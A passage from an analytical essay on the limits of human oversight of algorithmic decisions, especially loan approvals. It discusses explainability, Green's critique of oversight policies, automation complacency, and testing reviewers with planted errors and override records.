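The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) adopts four conditions for effective human oversight from Sterz and colleagues. A reviewer needs a way to intervene, the information to evaluate the system's decisions, real freedom to override them, and intentions that fit the role. An explanation provides only some of the information needed and does not meet the other three conditions.

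The EDPS gives examples of oversight failing for reasons other than poor explanations. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme sent welfare recipients debt notices based on mismatched income records. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but targets rewarded them for the number they issued, and many notices went out without proper review. Better explanations would not have given the Polish advisers more time or changed the Australian targets.

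The EDPS also counts the belief that explainable AI improves oversight as a flawed assumption. It argues that explanations mostly clarify routine decisions, while people need help with the unusual ones. It cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments and were significantly less accurate when they received a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation. The EDPS still recommends that systems be explainable, preferably by using models people can read directly. The two positions are compatible if the bank uses explanations as one aid among several and does not rely on them to catch errors.

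### Green's argument against relying on human review

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people are generally unable to do the checking the policies expect of them. As a result, he argued, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can point to the official who reviews each output. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame that official.

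Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would have to approve both before the agency could use the algorithm.

Explanations could make the problem he describes worse. A reviewer who is given reasons looks much better equipped than one who is given only a score, even if she catches no more errors. The EDPS similarly warns that coherent explanations can lend legitimacy to a flawed model.

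The child-welfare study gives reason to doubt the first step of Green's argument, because the screeners caught faulty scores. But they had the correct records and were free to use them. The argument still applies to any policy that requires a human reviewer without ensuring these conditions.

Another reply is that people would be worse off without a reviewer. An applicant whose recorded income is missing a zero needs someone who can correct it. That is a good reason to keep a person available, but it does not justify using a model that makes many subtler mistakes. The EDPS similarly says that human oversight should complement a sound system rather than compensate for a defective one.

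EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and a company might hope to avoid the restriction by adding a person to sign off on them. Züger and colleagues describe how the European Court of Justice limited this in a case about Schufa, the German credit reference agency. The court held that a decision can still count as automated if the person draws strongly on the system's output. A defender of oversight rules could also cite this ruling, since it makes a token reviewer less useful as a legal defence. But the test concerns how heavily the person relied on the output, and an officer who often departs from a model can still make its decisions worse.

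A flawed algorithm under weak oversight may still be better than people deciding alone, as the car-loan evidence suggests. Green's proposal allows for this, because an agency could present such evidence when it justifies the algorithm. His demand for public approval fits a government agency better than a private bank, but a banking supervisor could ask a bank for the same evidence. The AI Act's article on oversight does not require it.

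### Complacency and doubts about human review in 2026

Staff find it harder to stay alert to a model's mistakes as the model improves. If one recommendation in 100 is wrong, an officer with 20 files a day will meet an error about once a week. In *Another potential AI problem* (2026), Crosman reports that bank leaders and industry observers have begun to worry about "automation complacency", in which bored reviewers miss the mistakes of models that are usually right. Campbell (2026), in *Beware the AI sycophant and 'cognitive surrender'*, reports a related concern that AI programs can reinforce bad decisions and reduce the diversity of thought inside banks. A bank would still have to measure how many errors its own staff miss.

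It is doubtful that explanations keep bored staff attentive. An officer who has read 99 sensible explanations in a row has good reason to skim the next one, and if the explanations always look plausible, a wrong recommendation will not stand out.

Regulators question whether people can check every output, as well as whether they check carefully. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that it was probably unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for every action of an AI agent. Seers (2026), who reported the speech for Reuters, described it as a sign that the Bank might move towards AI-specific rules after years of insisting that existing ones were enough. If an agent makes thousands of payments an hour, a person has no time to read an explanation of each.

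At three roundtables that the Bank of England (2026) held with banks and insurers in late 2025, several participants also wanted risk management to put more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on what systems can do. They thought the traditional emphasis on understanding a model's inner workings was no longer tenable or fully effective for the most complex models. These firms would benefit from lighter validation, so their opinion isn't neutral. If risk management changes as they want, explanation teams will have less to pass on to staff.

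Other regulators are still pressing for human review. The European Banking Authority has been meeting national supervisors to make sure bankers adequately oversee work that AI is taking over, including repetitive back-office tasks, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs' AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026). The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a person can reasonably decide a mortgage application but not approve every step an agent takes.

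### Planted errors and records of overrides

Airport security staff who watch X-ray screens occasionally see a fake image of a weapon, at unpredictable times, and learn at once whether they caught it. This technique, called threat image projection, is used to keep them alert, and the EDPS recommends it as a model for overseeing automated decisions. A bank could do the same by adding test files with known errors, like those in the trial proposed earlier, to its officers' daily work.

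Planted errors also let the bank estimate how many errors its staff miss. Suppose officers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, or 60%, and report 24 real errors over the same period. If the real errors were as easy to catch as the planted ones, there were about 40, and officers missed about 16. With only 50 planted errors, the total could plausibly be from 32 to 52. The estimate covers only the kinds of error someone thought to plant, so it would not have revealed the parental-leave fault before anyone knew of it. Officers might also start overriding too much to pass the test, so the bank should also count the correct recommendations they reject.

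Records of overrides take less work to collect. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the system is right. If a bank's model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 recommendations, a loan officer who made no mistakes would agree with it 90% of the time. An officer who agrees 95% of the time overrides only 50 recommendations, so she misses at least half of the errors.

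Managers should also check who benefits from overrides. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals' own preferences influenced their choices whichever model they had. If a bank's officers override rejections twice as often for one nationality as for another, a manager can see that in the records and ask why, even if each officer has an honest reason for every case.

### Choosing which cases people see

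A bank can have its software refer only the uncertain cases to staff, so that they don't have to check everything. Züger and colleagues regard the yellow light in German lending, which sends unclear applications to a risk analyst, as good practice for other fields. The analyst gets fewer files and more time for each. But the EDPS warns that systems often can't detect the limits of their own competence. If the software referred only scores between 8% and 12%, it would not refer an applicant on parental leave whose score of 14% was badly wrong. The car-lending result is another reason for care, because staff who receive the difficult cases need better information than the model had.

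A second reviewer can help if she works independently. If each of two officers catches 40% of errors, and the errors one misses are unrelated to those the other misses, together they catch 64%. The EDPS distinguishes a second person who checks the first one's decision from two people who judge the case without seeing each other's answers. In the second arrangement, neither opinion influences the other. However, if both officers read the same plausible explanation, they may well miss the same errors, and together they will catch fewer than 64%. Having two officers judge each case also doubles the cost of review, so a bank might do it only for large loans.

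Checking a random sample of decisions afterwards is cheaper, and it makes patterns easier to spot because the reviewer sees many cases side by side. The main drawback, according to the EDPS, is that the harm may already have happened. The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and using the findings to improve the system and staff training.

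### Testing oversight before deployment

A bank could follow Green's advice and test its reviewers before using a model. It would take 1,000 old files, deliberately attach wrong recommendations to 100 of them, and have officers review the files at their normal pace. Some officers would see only the model's recommendation, while others would also see an explanation. The bank should set a pass mark beforehand, such as catching at least 50 of the 100 errors while overriding no more than 27 of the 900 correct recommendations. Officers who just met that standard would cut wrong decisions from 100 to 77.

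If the officers fail the test, the bank should not count their review as a safeguard. It could improve the model, restrict it to simpler loans or give the officers more information and time, and then repeat the test. If they pass equally well without the explanation, their oversight does not depend on it.

This covers only single cases. To test whether anyone would notice a pattern, the bank could give the staff who monitor the model a copy of its records in which approvals for one group slowly decline or defaults slowly rise. It would then measure how long they took to raise the alarm and how long the warning took to reach someone who could withdraw the model. Loan officers could also report anything odd in their own files, which would show whether their reports add to what the monitoring staff already see.
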